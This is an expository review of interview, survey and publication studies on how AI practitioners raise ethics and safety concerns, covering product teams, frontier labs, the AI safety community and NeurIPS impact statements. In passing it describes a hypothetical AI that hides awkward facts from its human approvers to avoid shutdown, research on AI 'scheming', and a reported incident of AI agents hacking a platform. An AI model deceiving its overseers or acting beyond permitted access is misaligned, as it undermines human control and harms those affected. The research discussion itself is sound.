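An engineer who finds the right colleague may learn that the colleague can't order a change. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. The interviewees found most product teams agreeable, but product managers controlled the time and money, and fixing a biased model might require collecting new data or relabelling the old. Teams also tended to ask for advice late, when the model was already trained and any change threatened the launch date. One former employee recalled that colleagues weren't hostile but said they had no time because they had to get to launch.

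Competition makes deadlines hard to move. A software engineer told Madaio and colleagues that rivals released something every week and that a company that took three years over a product would die. An executive in the study by Metcalf and colleagues feared that following rules before they existed would put a company at a disadvantage. If they were right, even a company whose staff all wanted a slower, more careful process might not get one unless competitors slowed down too.

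Performance targets create a separate difficulty. Many technology companies choose a "North Star" metric, a number such as revenue or monthly users that every team tries to raise. If an engineer makes image captions fairer after two weeks of work but the number of users stays the same, the engineer has no increase to report at the next quarterly review.

A doctoral student told Ali and colleagues about an internship at a company that made its money by keeping people on its platform. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving the platform alone than by slowing users down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, so the company carried on as before. In effect, only the people who expected harm had to prove their case. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations of this kind broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied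 on.

Holstein and colleagues asked roughly 70 of their survey respondents how accurate it was to say that their team had a fairness metric, and only 23% answered at least "very" accurate. Engineers who were given fairness software wanted to know what score to reach, 80% or 85%, and ethics staff often had no answer. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees considered misleading metrics a greater threat than missing ones. A team that reaches its target may stop looking for harms that the metric doesn't measure.

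### Dropping, softening or escalating the concern

A team can drop a fairness concern without ever deciding against it, even if everyone on the team cares about fairness. One participant told Madaio and colleagues that when a team has too much to do, it first abandons whatever isn't part of an official process.

Others raise the same concern in different terms. A doctoral student who had worked in ethics roles at several companies told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works well for the captioning error, since anyone would agree that a caption calling a doctor a nurse is wrong. It would work less well for a product that does what the customer wants but harms someone else.

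Widder and Nafus describe a computer vision team that was asked by a client to track garment workers. A member of the team watched the training videos, which showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Nobody on the team wanted the job, so they kept giving it low priority until the client went away. This left their employer with no record of an objection. In Zhang's 2019 survey, most opponents of autonomous weapons said they would avoid working on them, and the garment project is an example of avoidance in practice.

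Some practitioners escalate their concerns. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, one practitioner sent screenshots of a system's bad results to influential colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. This appeal to reputation sometimes secured funding for responsible AI work, but it is presumably less useful for harms that a journalist would never discover.

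Escalating an ethical concern can harm the person who does it. A participant in one of the checklist workshops felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel", and others feared for their careers. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Another had started a company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to have to blow the whistle and saw nothing to protect him. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

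Nearly all these accounts come from people who raised concerns, and interviews alone can't establish whether the concerns were justified. A product manager might remember the same meeting as one where the team sensibly chose to deal with a more serious problem first. The one director in Ali's study, who gives some idea of the other side, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, though academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

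Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, so at most one in six took part, roughly the response rate of a large email survey. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The study understates the risk of speaking up if frightened employees stayed silent, but overstates it if people with a grievance were more willing to talk.

### What checklists can change

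Madaio's team wanted to know whether a checklist would make concerns easier to raise. They drafted one while conducting 14 interviews, then revised it over two rounds of workshops. Participants hoped it would work like the "big red button" in software security, which lets anyone stop a release without being seen as a troublemaker. An engineer takes less personal risk in asking about biased captions when the checklist requires the question.

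Participants also worried that teams would tick the boxes and consider the product fair. Something similar had happened in aviation, where airline pilots in the 1980s skipped or combined checklist items they thought redundant, and a series of crashes followed. Madaio's team therefore avoided yes-or-no questions and numerical thresholds. For one item, a team examines its plans for possible harm to different groups and weighs that harm against the expected benefits. This is harder to do without thinking than ticking a box, but a hurried team can still write a sentence and move on.

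Participants thought a checklist would achieve little unless senior managers made fairness a priority. One used the word "magic" to describe the effect of a chief technology officer telling staff to think about ethics. The workshops recorded what practitioners expected from a checklist but did not test whether one improves a product. In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues note that general-purpose checklists can be too vague for a particular team to use.

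A few of the people in Ali's study worked at companies with a stronger process. Teams there had to assess a product's likely effects at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any sensitive use. Most of these interviewees liked the process because it brought in experts while the design could still change. It also settled in advance who had to deal with a problem.

### Teams that build on language models

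Many product teams no longer train their own models. Instead, they write prompts for another company's large language model and connect it to their product. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) covers 19 practitioners who work this way, in fields such as healthcare, legal services and education.

A team that only writes prompts for a supplier's model can't change the model's training data, which rules out a common remedy. Among the respondents to Holstein's survey whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data. A team that only writes prompts can reword the instructions, filter the output, change supplier or complain to the supplier, which may have thousands of other customers. The division of responsibility that Widder and Nafus described now affects teams that once controlled the whole system. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes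 the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make failures hard to trace and each company can plausibly blame another.

Practitioners still find it difficult to measure harm. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) is based on interviews with 12 practitioners who wanted to measure whether systems based on language models stereotype or demean social groups. They often couldn't use tests published by academics. Some tests didn't measure what the teams needed to know, and practical or institutional obstacles kept them from using even good ones. Seven years earlier, Holstein's interviewees had similarly complained that existing fairness metrics suited decisions such as hiring better than chatbots or web search.

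Indifference can also be an obstacle. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on observations of internal meetings at a technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI practices. The researchers had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but concluded that practitioners' detachment from the process and resistance to it were the more urgent problem. Earlier interview studies had mostly recruited people who cared about ethics and could not get others to act, while this study also observed people who were detached or resistant. It covers only one organisation, but observing meetings gives better evidence about unwilling staff than interviewing volunteers does.

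### Whether the obstacles have changed

Deng and colleagues reviewed studies up to August 2025 and concluded that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI, that work on it has become more professional and routine, and that more companies use tools and guidelines. They also found that practitioners still lack training and organisational support, and that the tools often don't suit the product at hand.

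The growth of professional roles is the most believable of these changes, because it doesn't depend on how people describe their own attitudes. In 2019 many of Rakova's interviewees did responsible AI work as volunteers, while by 2022 Ali's team could recruit mainly from people hired to do it. But people in these roles don't necessarily have influence. When Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies, six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Some employees do the work even without such a team. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found practitioners going beyond their job descriptions to explain fairness to colleagues in other roles.

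Companies have also cut AI ethics jobs. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, and Meta broke up its responsible AI team later that year, moving most of its members to generative AI products. Closing a team may end its work or move it to people closer to the product. Interviews with people who still hold such jobs can't show which happened, and they leave out those who were overruled and lost their jobs.

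The evidence that ordinary engineers have become more concerned is much weaker. One of Ali's interviewees thought the public had become more aware of AI's harms over five years and that product teams had become more receptive. Researchers may hear more about ethics now because there are more ethics specialists to interview. To measure a change in attitudes, they would need to interview the same kinds of people each time, but the studies covered product teams first, then volunteers, then specialists, and recently teams that use other companies' models.

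The samples are too small to measure a trend in any case. Eleven of Rakova's 26 interviewees were volunteers. Even if both samples were random, a drop would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if a later group of 26 included three or fewer volunteers. Rakova's sample and most of the others were not random, because people recruited their acquaintances. Most interviewees also worked in the United States or other Western countries, so these studies provide almost no evidence about how engineers in China or India would raise concerns.

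Even so, separate research teams, working in different years and partly in different countries, heard that responsibility was unclear and that product goals took priority over ethics. Either obstacle is therefore unlikely to have been limited to one company. Both still existed in the early 2020s, though they could have become much rarer without these studies detecting it. Deng and colleagues call for more ethnography and for research that follows practitioners over time. Researchers could, for example, return to the same product teams every few years and count how many of the concerns team members raised had led to product changes.

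## Interviews and fieldwork among safety researchers and frontier labs

Interviewers have also asked researchers about catastrophic risk. In one set of interviews, more than half of the machine learning researchers agreed, at least for part of the conversation, that advanced AI would not do quite what its designers intended and that this was dangerous, but few of them wanted to work on the problem. In another set, staff at frontier labs said they routinely discuss such dangers, while some academics said colleagues might ridicule them for doing so. Outsiders have had little chance to observe a frontier lab at work and check these accounts.

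### Talking researchers through the argument

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, which is unusual in interview research. The other five came through recommendations.

Gates presented two arguments to the interviewees, using the example of an AI that runs a company. The first was the alignment problem. Nobody knows how to translate human values into a form that a machine can optimise, so the AI might not do quite what its designers intended. The second was about instrumental incentives, where the AI might notice that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, and so leave awkward facts out of a memo to the humans who approve its work.

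*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) describes the interviewees as split on both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the first, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. A questionnaire that recorded one answer per person would not have shown this overlap.

Some of those who rejected the first argument expected researchers to solve the problem as they developed AI. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, or that companies would test systems before releasing them. The most common objections to the second argument were that designers would not give an AI goals that led to such behaviour, and that people or other AIs would supervise it. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about misuse, and 11 said other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Many assumed that governments,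 leading companies or society in general would keep things under control, much as engineers on product teams expected someone else in the supply chain to deal with bias.

The interviews also suggest that surveys make researchers' forecasts look more certain than they are. Three quarters of the interviewees thought that AI able to replace all human workers would arrive eventually, but only about a third of those, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample, said it would come within 50 years. ESPAI, which surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences that year, produced a forecast of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 37 years. Interviewees could answer "never" or give a very wide range, while ESPAI asked everyone for years or percentages.

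Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. If none of the people who weren't asked had changed their minds, the share of all interviewees would be 25%. Five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. ChatGPT can't explain these follow-up results because it hadn't been released yet. But there was no comparison group, and some people may have wanted to be polite about a conversation they had enjoyed.

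Field's later experiment found no clear effect from reading a short text about AI risk. A conversation may work better because the interviewer can answer objections. The material may also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites Gates's finding that machine learning researchers preferred technical writing by people in their own field to philosophical arguments.

Accepting the alignment argument seldom made people want to work on the problem. Gates asked 55 interviewees about working on it, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Among people who answered both questions, 68% of those who had called the argument valid did not want to work on the problem, compared with 69% of those who had not called it valid. The second group contained only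 13 people, so the comparison is rough. One person did most of the classifying of answers, and nobody checked all of it.

### Frontier labs and universities on automated research

An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones, until progress no longer depends on people. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this possibility in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked for non-profits or other companies.

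Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews people said it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. But Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through a training programme for safety researchers. They tried to include sceptics, but people who think the subject is silly were presumably less likely to be invited or to accept.

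Lab and university researchers differed most clearly over how hard automation would be. Most lab researchers thought steady improvements to existing methods would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce an idea that transforms a field, partly because even people can't recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one lab researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden takeoff.

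The two groups also described very different workplaces. All the frontier lab staff reported regular discussions of AI that improves itself, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised the dangers themselves. One student said that a person who brought up such ideas in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics might fear for their funding. A professor from China said that people there also tended to dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese AI companies cared more about useful products.

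Interviewees offered several explanations. Lab researchers had watched confident predictions of failure turn out to be wrong. Labs also need to impress investors, and they attract people who already believe in rapid progress. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI and work in a culture that rewards criticism. If first-hand experience of progress were the main reason, the four former lab employees should have agreed with their old colleagues, but their views were mixed. Four people are too few to settle the question, and some may have left their labs because they disagreed.

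The study's totals are less reliable than its descriptions. The abstract reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for internal use, but the results section says that half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models that can do AI research internal. The abstract also lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, though it came up in only six interviews. Field alone developed the answer categories. For some questions, Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the participants' positions, even though its maker, Anthropic, was one of the companies under discussion.

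### How the safety community produces knowledge

The academics in these interviews described pressure to be sceptical. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the social side of technology, has described the opposite pressure among people who worry about catastrophic risk. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that these people form an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

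Ahmed and colleagues base their argument on online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. At each step the student meets people who share the same assumptions. Prizes can have a similar effect, since the sponsor chooses the question and the judges.

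Money helped the community grow. In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said the study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was funding such work through the FTX Future Fund. Some computer science professors used the fund's grants to take time off teaching and did not ask what the funder believed. Ahmed also described forum users advising one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. If that was common, outsiders could mistake parts of one network for independent sources.

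Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. New members of the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco area share offices, friends or homes with colleagues and funders. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel about "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion".

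Defenders of these arrangements say that universities left them little choice. David Krueger, one of Field's co-authors, told Transformer that until recently most academics had considered the subject "very fringe", and government agencies have shown little interest in funding it. Journals and conferences are also slow. Even a fast conference takes three months, which Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said is like three years elsewhere. Other machine learning researchers, like those in safety, also post papers online before peer review.

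Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue that had a similar origin. One of the editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that several of its articles had struggled to find a publisher and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Another editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the computing community. Both groups felt that mainstream reviewers did not welcome their subject, and turned to sympathetic colleagues instead. That doesn't make either group wrong, but it weakens the complaint that this practice is unique to AI safety.

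Recruitment and funding can explain why people in a community agree, but that doesn't show their shared belief is false. The criticism is stronger when critics can explain how errors survive. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts to teach apes language about fifty years ago. The paper warns that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into a model's odd behaviour.

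A better test would be whether outsiders can confirm the field's findings. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. But new papers appear before anyone has had time to replicate them, so this method would find few replications in any field. Navaie also coded the papers alone and did not examine ordinary machine learning papers for comparison.

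### What researchers think of each other's methods

Some of the distrust between safety and ethics researchers concerns what counts as good evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 experts from both communities and interviewed 17 about research with human subjects, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. It grouped the experts as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative researchers. A technical researcher may work on fairness and a sociotechnical one on safety, so these groups don't exactly match the two communities.

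Participants rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including human extinction and the loss of human skills. Sociotechnical researchers preferred studies with people to methods such as automated benchmarks, rating the human studies 0.74 points higher on average for serious risks that were already present. The gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future risks. These estimates imply that technical researchers rated the two kinds of method almost equally for a serious future risk such as extinction (0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09), but they still preferred studies with people for serious harms that already exist.

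The groups largely agreed on how serious the four risks were, so their disagreements about methods may not come from different views of the danger. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers, but another complained about colleagues' obsession with a single metric that rests on an arbitrary scale. Cost also affects the choice of method. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had given up a $300,000 study with human subjects.

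Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less than the others. A governance researcher said that at events meant for both communities "the safety groups have money and presence". However, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area, and several interviewees thought the communities had similar goals. The survey recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring these communities together, so it probably missed researchers who refuse to deal with the other side.

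### Why outsiders seldom see inside a frontier lab

None of these studies involved months of observation inside a frontier lab. An observer could see whether the discussions of risk that staff described ever delay a product, or whether people who object lose influence. Labs have strong reasons to refuse that access. In 12 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, people expected labs to withhold models that can do AI research in order to protect a competitive advantage. A company worried about its advantage is unlikely to let a sociologist sit in on research meetings and publish what happened.

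Employees can't easily supply the missing evidence themselves. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff complained in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Companies also review research before it is published. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Some of the missing evidence may therefore never have been produced.

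Researchers who want interviews depend on staff for access. In the study by Field and colleagues, 10 of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. Field and colleagues also asked people to recommend someone who disagreed with them. This helps to broaden the sample, but it reaches only people whom insiders know and trust. All participants could review their quotations before publication, which protects people who could lose their jobs but also lets them remove the most revealing remarks.

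Researchers with connections to the safety community get interviews more easily. Field and colleagues did their study through a safety training programme, and an organisation that promotes the growth of the safety field supported the analysis of Gates's interviews. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 safety experts about what the field should try to achieve, appeared on the website of a safety research organisation. Such interviewers understand the subject and the people, but may not question assumptions they share with them. Ahmed and colleagues are more independent. According to a talk notice from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the group has a second project on how alignment researchers do their daily work.

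Labs have the best access to their own staff. Field and colleagues interviewed seven current lab researchers, while Anthropic's staff survey of August 2026 covered nearly two hundred times as many people. But Anthropic chose the questions, and the main results don't show how many employees think their own company is moving too fast.

### What journalists can add

Reporters can speak to employees without the company's permission and publish within days. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), a September 2026 report for the American broadcaster NPR, described researchers who thought the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind. The report followed a resignation at Anthropic and an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

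Such reports are good evidence that some researchers hold a view, but poor evidence of how many do. A reporter covering a resignation looks for people who can explain the worry, and contented employees have little reason to respond. Gates, by contrast, began with a random sample and asked most interviewees broadly similar questions. Comparing the NPR report with those interviews therefore can't establish whether concern grew between 2022 and 2026.

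Journalism is more useful on what companies do than on what their employees privately fear, because a review process leaves emails, rejected drafts and other witnesses that a reporter can check one employee's story against. Transformer attributes its description of OpenAI's process to a single anonymous source. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said on the record that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure and that such insulation was probably harder to maintain now. His account is consistent with Transformer's claim that companies began to tighten their controls around 2022, but he could not say first-hand how the process worked after he left.

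Choosing between named and anonymous sources is difficult. The researchers Transformer quotes by name worked at universities, non-profits or other organisations outside the frontier labs, while its most specific criticism of OpenAI came from someone who feared retaliation. Current lab employees sometimes speak openly, though they know their managers will read what they say. Signatories of the July 2026 statement, for example, explained their differing reasons for signing.

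Ahmed told UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropic money places journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that some arrive already committed to the safety community's view of AI. In an article criticising that community's closed circle of donors and researchers, Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. The funding evidently did not prevent that criticism, but it could still influence which stories Transformer pursues.

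## What research papers and impact statements show

Anyone can study what researchers publish, whereas surveys and interviews reach only people who agree to take part. Until 2020, influential machine learning papers almost never mentioned that the work could do harm. That year a leading conference began requiring a statement about each paper's effects on society, and nine in ten accepted papers included one. When the statement became optional a year later, the share fell to about a third. Papers on AI safety have become far more common since 2023, though few deal directly with catastrophic risks.

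### What influential papers treated as important

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues analysed 100 of the most cited papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality that its authors presented as desirable, such as accuracy or speed. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them. They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a social need and how far it discussed possible harm.

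Of the 100 papers, 96% valued performance and 77% valued novelty, but none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. About 68% did not mention any need in society, and another 17% named one without explaining how the research would help. Only 4% rigorously explained how the research would meet a need. Two papers mentioned possible harm, and only one discussed it. The 98 that did not mention harm included work on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

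Two people independently coded 40% of the papers. They agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed (kappa 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed more on whether a paper discussed harm (kappa 0.79), so the finding about harm is more reliable.

Birhane's team chose highly cited conference papers partly because researchers write them to win reviewers' approval. The results are therefore better evidence of what authors expected their colleagues to reward than of what they privately believed. A researcher who worried about surveillance had only a few pages to work with, and reviewers didn't ask for a discussion of it. The 2022 survey of language specialists found that researchers underestimated how critical their colleagues were, so many authors could have left out the same worry because each assumed nobody else shared it.

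### The NeurIPS rule

In 2020 NeurIPS required all authors to add a section on "possible societal consequences—both positive and negative". The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them. Reviewers had to check whether the section was adequate but, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), could not reject a paper solely because the section was inadequate.

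Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, about one in 700 of the more than 9,400 papers submitted that year. They then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

NeurIPS replaced the rule with a checklist after a year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The checklist asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, and they could answer "no". It also covered other matters, such as whether others could reproduce the results. Any discussion of negative effects now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised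 from eight pages to nine. They also gave themselves the power to reject papers on ethical grounds in extreme cases. That August, NeurIPS (2021) published guidelines asking authors to consider whether their data contained personal information or might worsen bias.

Other parts of the field copied the approach. The computer vision conference CVPR adapted the guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022). ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for research on language processing, based its checklist largely on NeurIPS's.

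### What authors wrote in 2020

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. The median length was 138 words, about one paragraph. The shortest consisted of "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

Ashurst's team judged that 185 papers (10%) had in effect declined to provide a statement. Because 74 short statements were ambiguous, another reader could have put the share anywhere between 7% and 11%. Authors declined in 25% of papers on theory, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The rate differed little by employer. It was 11% for papers written entirely by academics and 7% for those written entirely by company researchers, though the second figure represents only eight papers.

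Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement used words meaning "positive" 4.6 times and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Counting words is a crude test, because an author can describe a harm without using any of the listed words. However, Ashurst and colleagues cite Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 statements more closely and also found that some authors mentioned harms only briefly, left them out or said there were none.

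Authors mostly mentioned familiar harms. Nanayakkara's team found bias mentioned in 24% of their sample, privacy in 19% and effects on labour in 6%. Ashurst's list of the 30 most common words about society includes "privacy", "fairness" and "safety", but no word for extinction or for losing control of AI. Each statement covered the effects of one paper, so an author who feared advanced AI in general might have had no reason to say so in a statement about image compression.

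Impact statements from papers with only American authors averaged 182 words, and those from papers with only Chinese authors averaged 135. The gap is weak evidence of a difference in concern, because NeurIPS requires English, which was probably a second language for many of the Chinese authors.

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked researchers what they thought of writing broader impact statements. Of the 50 who responded, 37 had submitted a paper that year. A large majority of the submitters had spent less than two hours on the statement. More than three quarters believed that it had not affected the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued being made to think about the effects of their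 work.

Respondents rejected "broader impact" as the right way to frame the requirement by 56% to 44%. The question was about framing, so the result doesn't show that most researchers opposed thinking about consequences. The sample was also small and self-selected. Abuhamad and Rheault circulated the questionnaire through social media, mailing lists and chat groups, where people with strong opinions about the rule were the most likely to respond.

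### Belief or compliance

The change in 2021 lets researchers compare what authors wrote when required to with what they wrote by choice. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and extracted the passages that followed (*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, 2022).

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
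| Discussion of effects on society | Required | Encouraged |
| Counted towards the page limit | No | Yes |
| Accepted papers | 1,898 | 2,334 |
| Share with a statement | 90% | 33% |
| Median length | 138 words | 113 words |

If authors had similar attitudes in both years, about 57% of papers in 2020 included a statement only because of the rule. Most of the 2020 statements would then be evidence of compliance rather than concern.

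The true drop may have been smaller. Liu's team read 12 of the 1,566 papers in which their software had found no discussion of effects on society, and the software was right about all 12. But a sample of 12 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 22%. At that rate, around 345 more papers would have discussed these effects, and the share for 2021 would be 48%. The drop would still be more than 40 points.

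The 33% is also an uncertain measure of how many authors cared. Some may have wanted to discuss harms but needed the space for an experiment that a reviewer was likely to ask about. Others may have been complying even in 2021, because the checklist still included the question and the organisers had said that "yes" was generally the better answer. Authors who prove an abstract theorem may also have nothing useful to say about its effects. In 2020, 75% of theory papers included a statement, although the instructions let very theoretical work skip it. Their authors may have included it out of real interest, or out of caution because they didn't know what reviewers expected.

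Liu and colleagues studied a random sample of 231 impact statements from 2021. The instructions that year asked about negative effects, but 36% of the statements discussed positive ones, sometimes exclusively. Authors wrote about malicious users in 14% of the statements and about people applying a model in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose in 18%. Liu's team interprets these passages as showing that authors felt they had little control over the harm. Malicious use and misuse were also the two most common main worries in O'Donovan's survey three years later, so the conference's instructions alone don't explain the focus on them.

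Only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) suggested a way to reduce the harm, and five (2%) reported that the authors had done something about it. Only a third of papers had a statement, so fewer than 1% of accepted papers contained one reporting such action. Authors may have taken precautions that they described elsewhere in the paper or not at all. But changing a method takes much more work than writing that criminals might misuse it, so the five statements are much stronger evidence of concern than the others.

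### Why researchers seldom look ahead

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of them in AI or a related area. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so on their own initiative. They thought about consequences when prompted by a grant application, an ethics committee or a conference, or after something had gone wrong. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project. Another spent nights fixing a language system after a demo of it drew more than a million attempts to make it misbehave.

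Interviewees said they had no method for predicting consequences and that universities rewarded them for publishing quickly. Some relied on their university's review board, but these boards protect people who take part in experiments, and American rules prevent the boards from considering a study's wider effects on society. Several students expected their supervisors to notice problems, while some professors thought students had learned to do so in ethics courses.

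Good intentions could also discourage scrutiny. One professor said it made little sense to worry about harm from research that aimed to solve a social problem. Others thought their prototypes were too obscure to be misused, though none could say when a project would become important enough to check. Do and colleagues had chosen people whose work could lead to systems for the general public, and nine of the 20 had already released such a system.

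Interviewees can easily agree that consequences matter, so their unanimous answer is weak evidence of strong concern. Their admission that they did little about it is more convincing because it makes them look worse. The interviews also help explain the impact statements at NeurIPS. A researcher can sincerely think that consequences are important, never consider them while designing a study, and then write a vague paragraph an hour before the deadline. One interviewee made a similar point, saying that such statements prompt people to think about society when they write a paper rather than when they plan the research.

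### The growth of safety papers

Paper counts show how much researchers work on a subject, whatever they say about its importance. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%). Their share grew fastest after 2023, from 1.5% that year to 4.0% in 2024. Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences nearly tripled in size. If safety had kept its 2020 share, there would have been only about 100 safety papers in 2025.

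Silva and Oduro conclude that papers on safety overtook those on ethics in 2025. The lead was 69 papers, so a slightly narrower definition of safety would have reversed the order. They counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and put general work on reliability in a separate category. In total over six years, they found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety and found about equal numbers over roughly the same period. The rapid growth in safety papers depends much less on the definition than the comparison with ethics does.

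Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Interpretability researchers may do the work because they fear a takeover, are curious about the science or want to build a better product, and readers can seldom tell which from an abstract. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the share of researchers who fear catastrophe rose thirteenfold.

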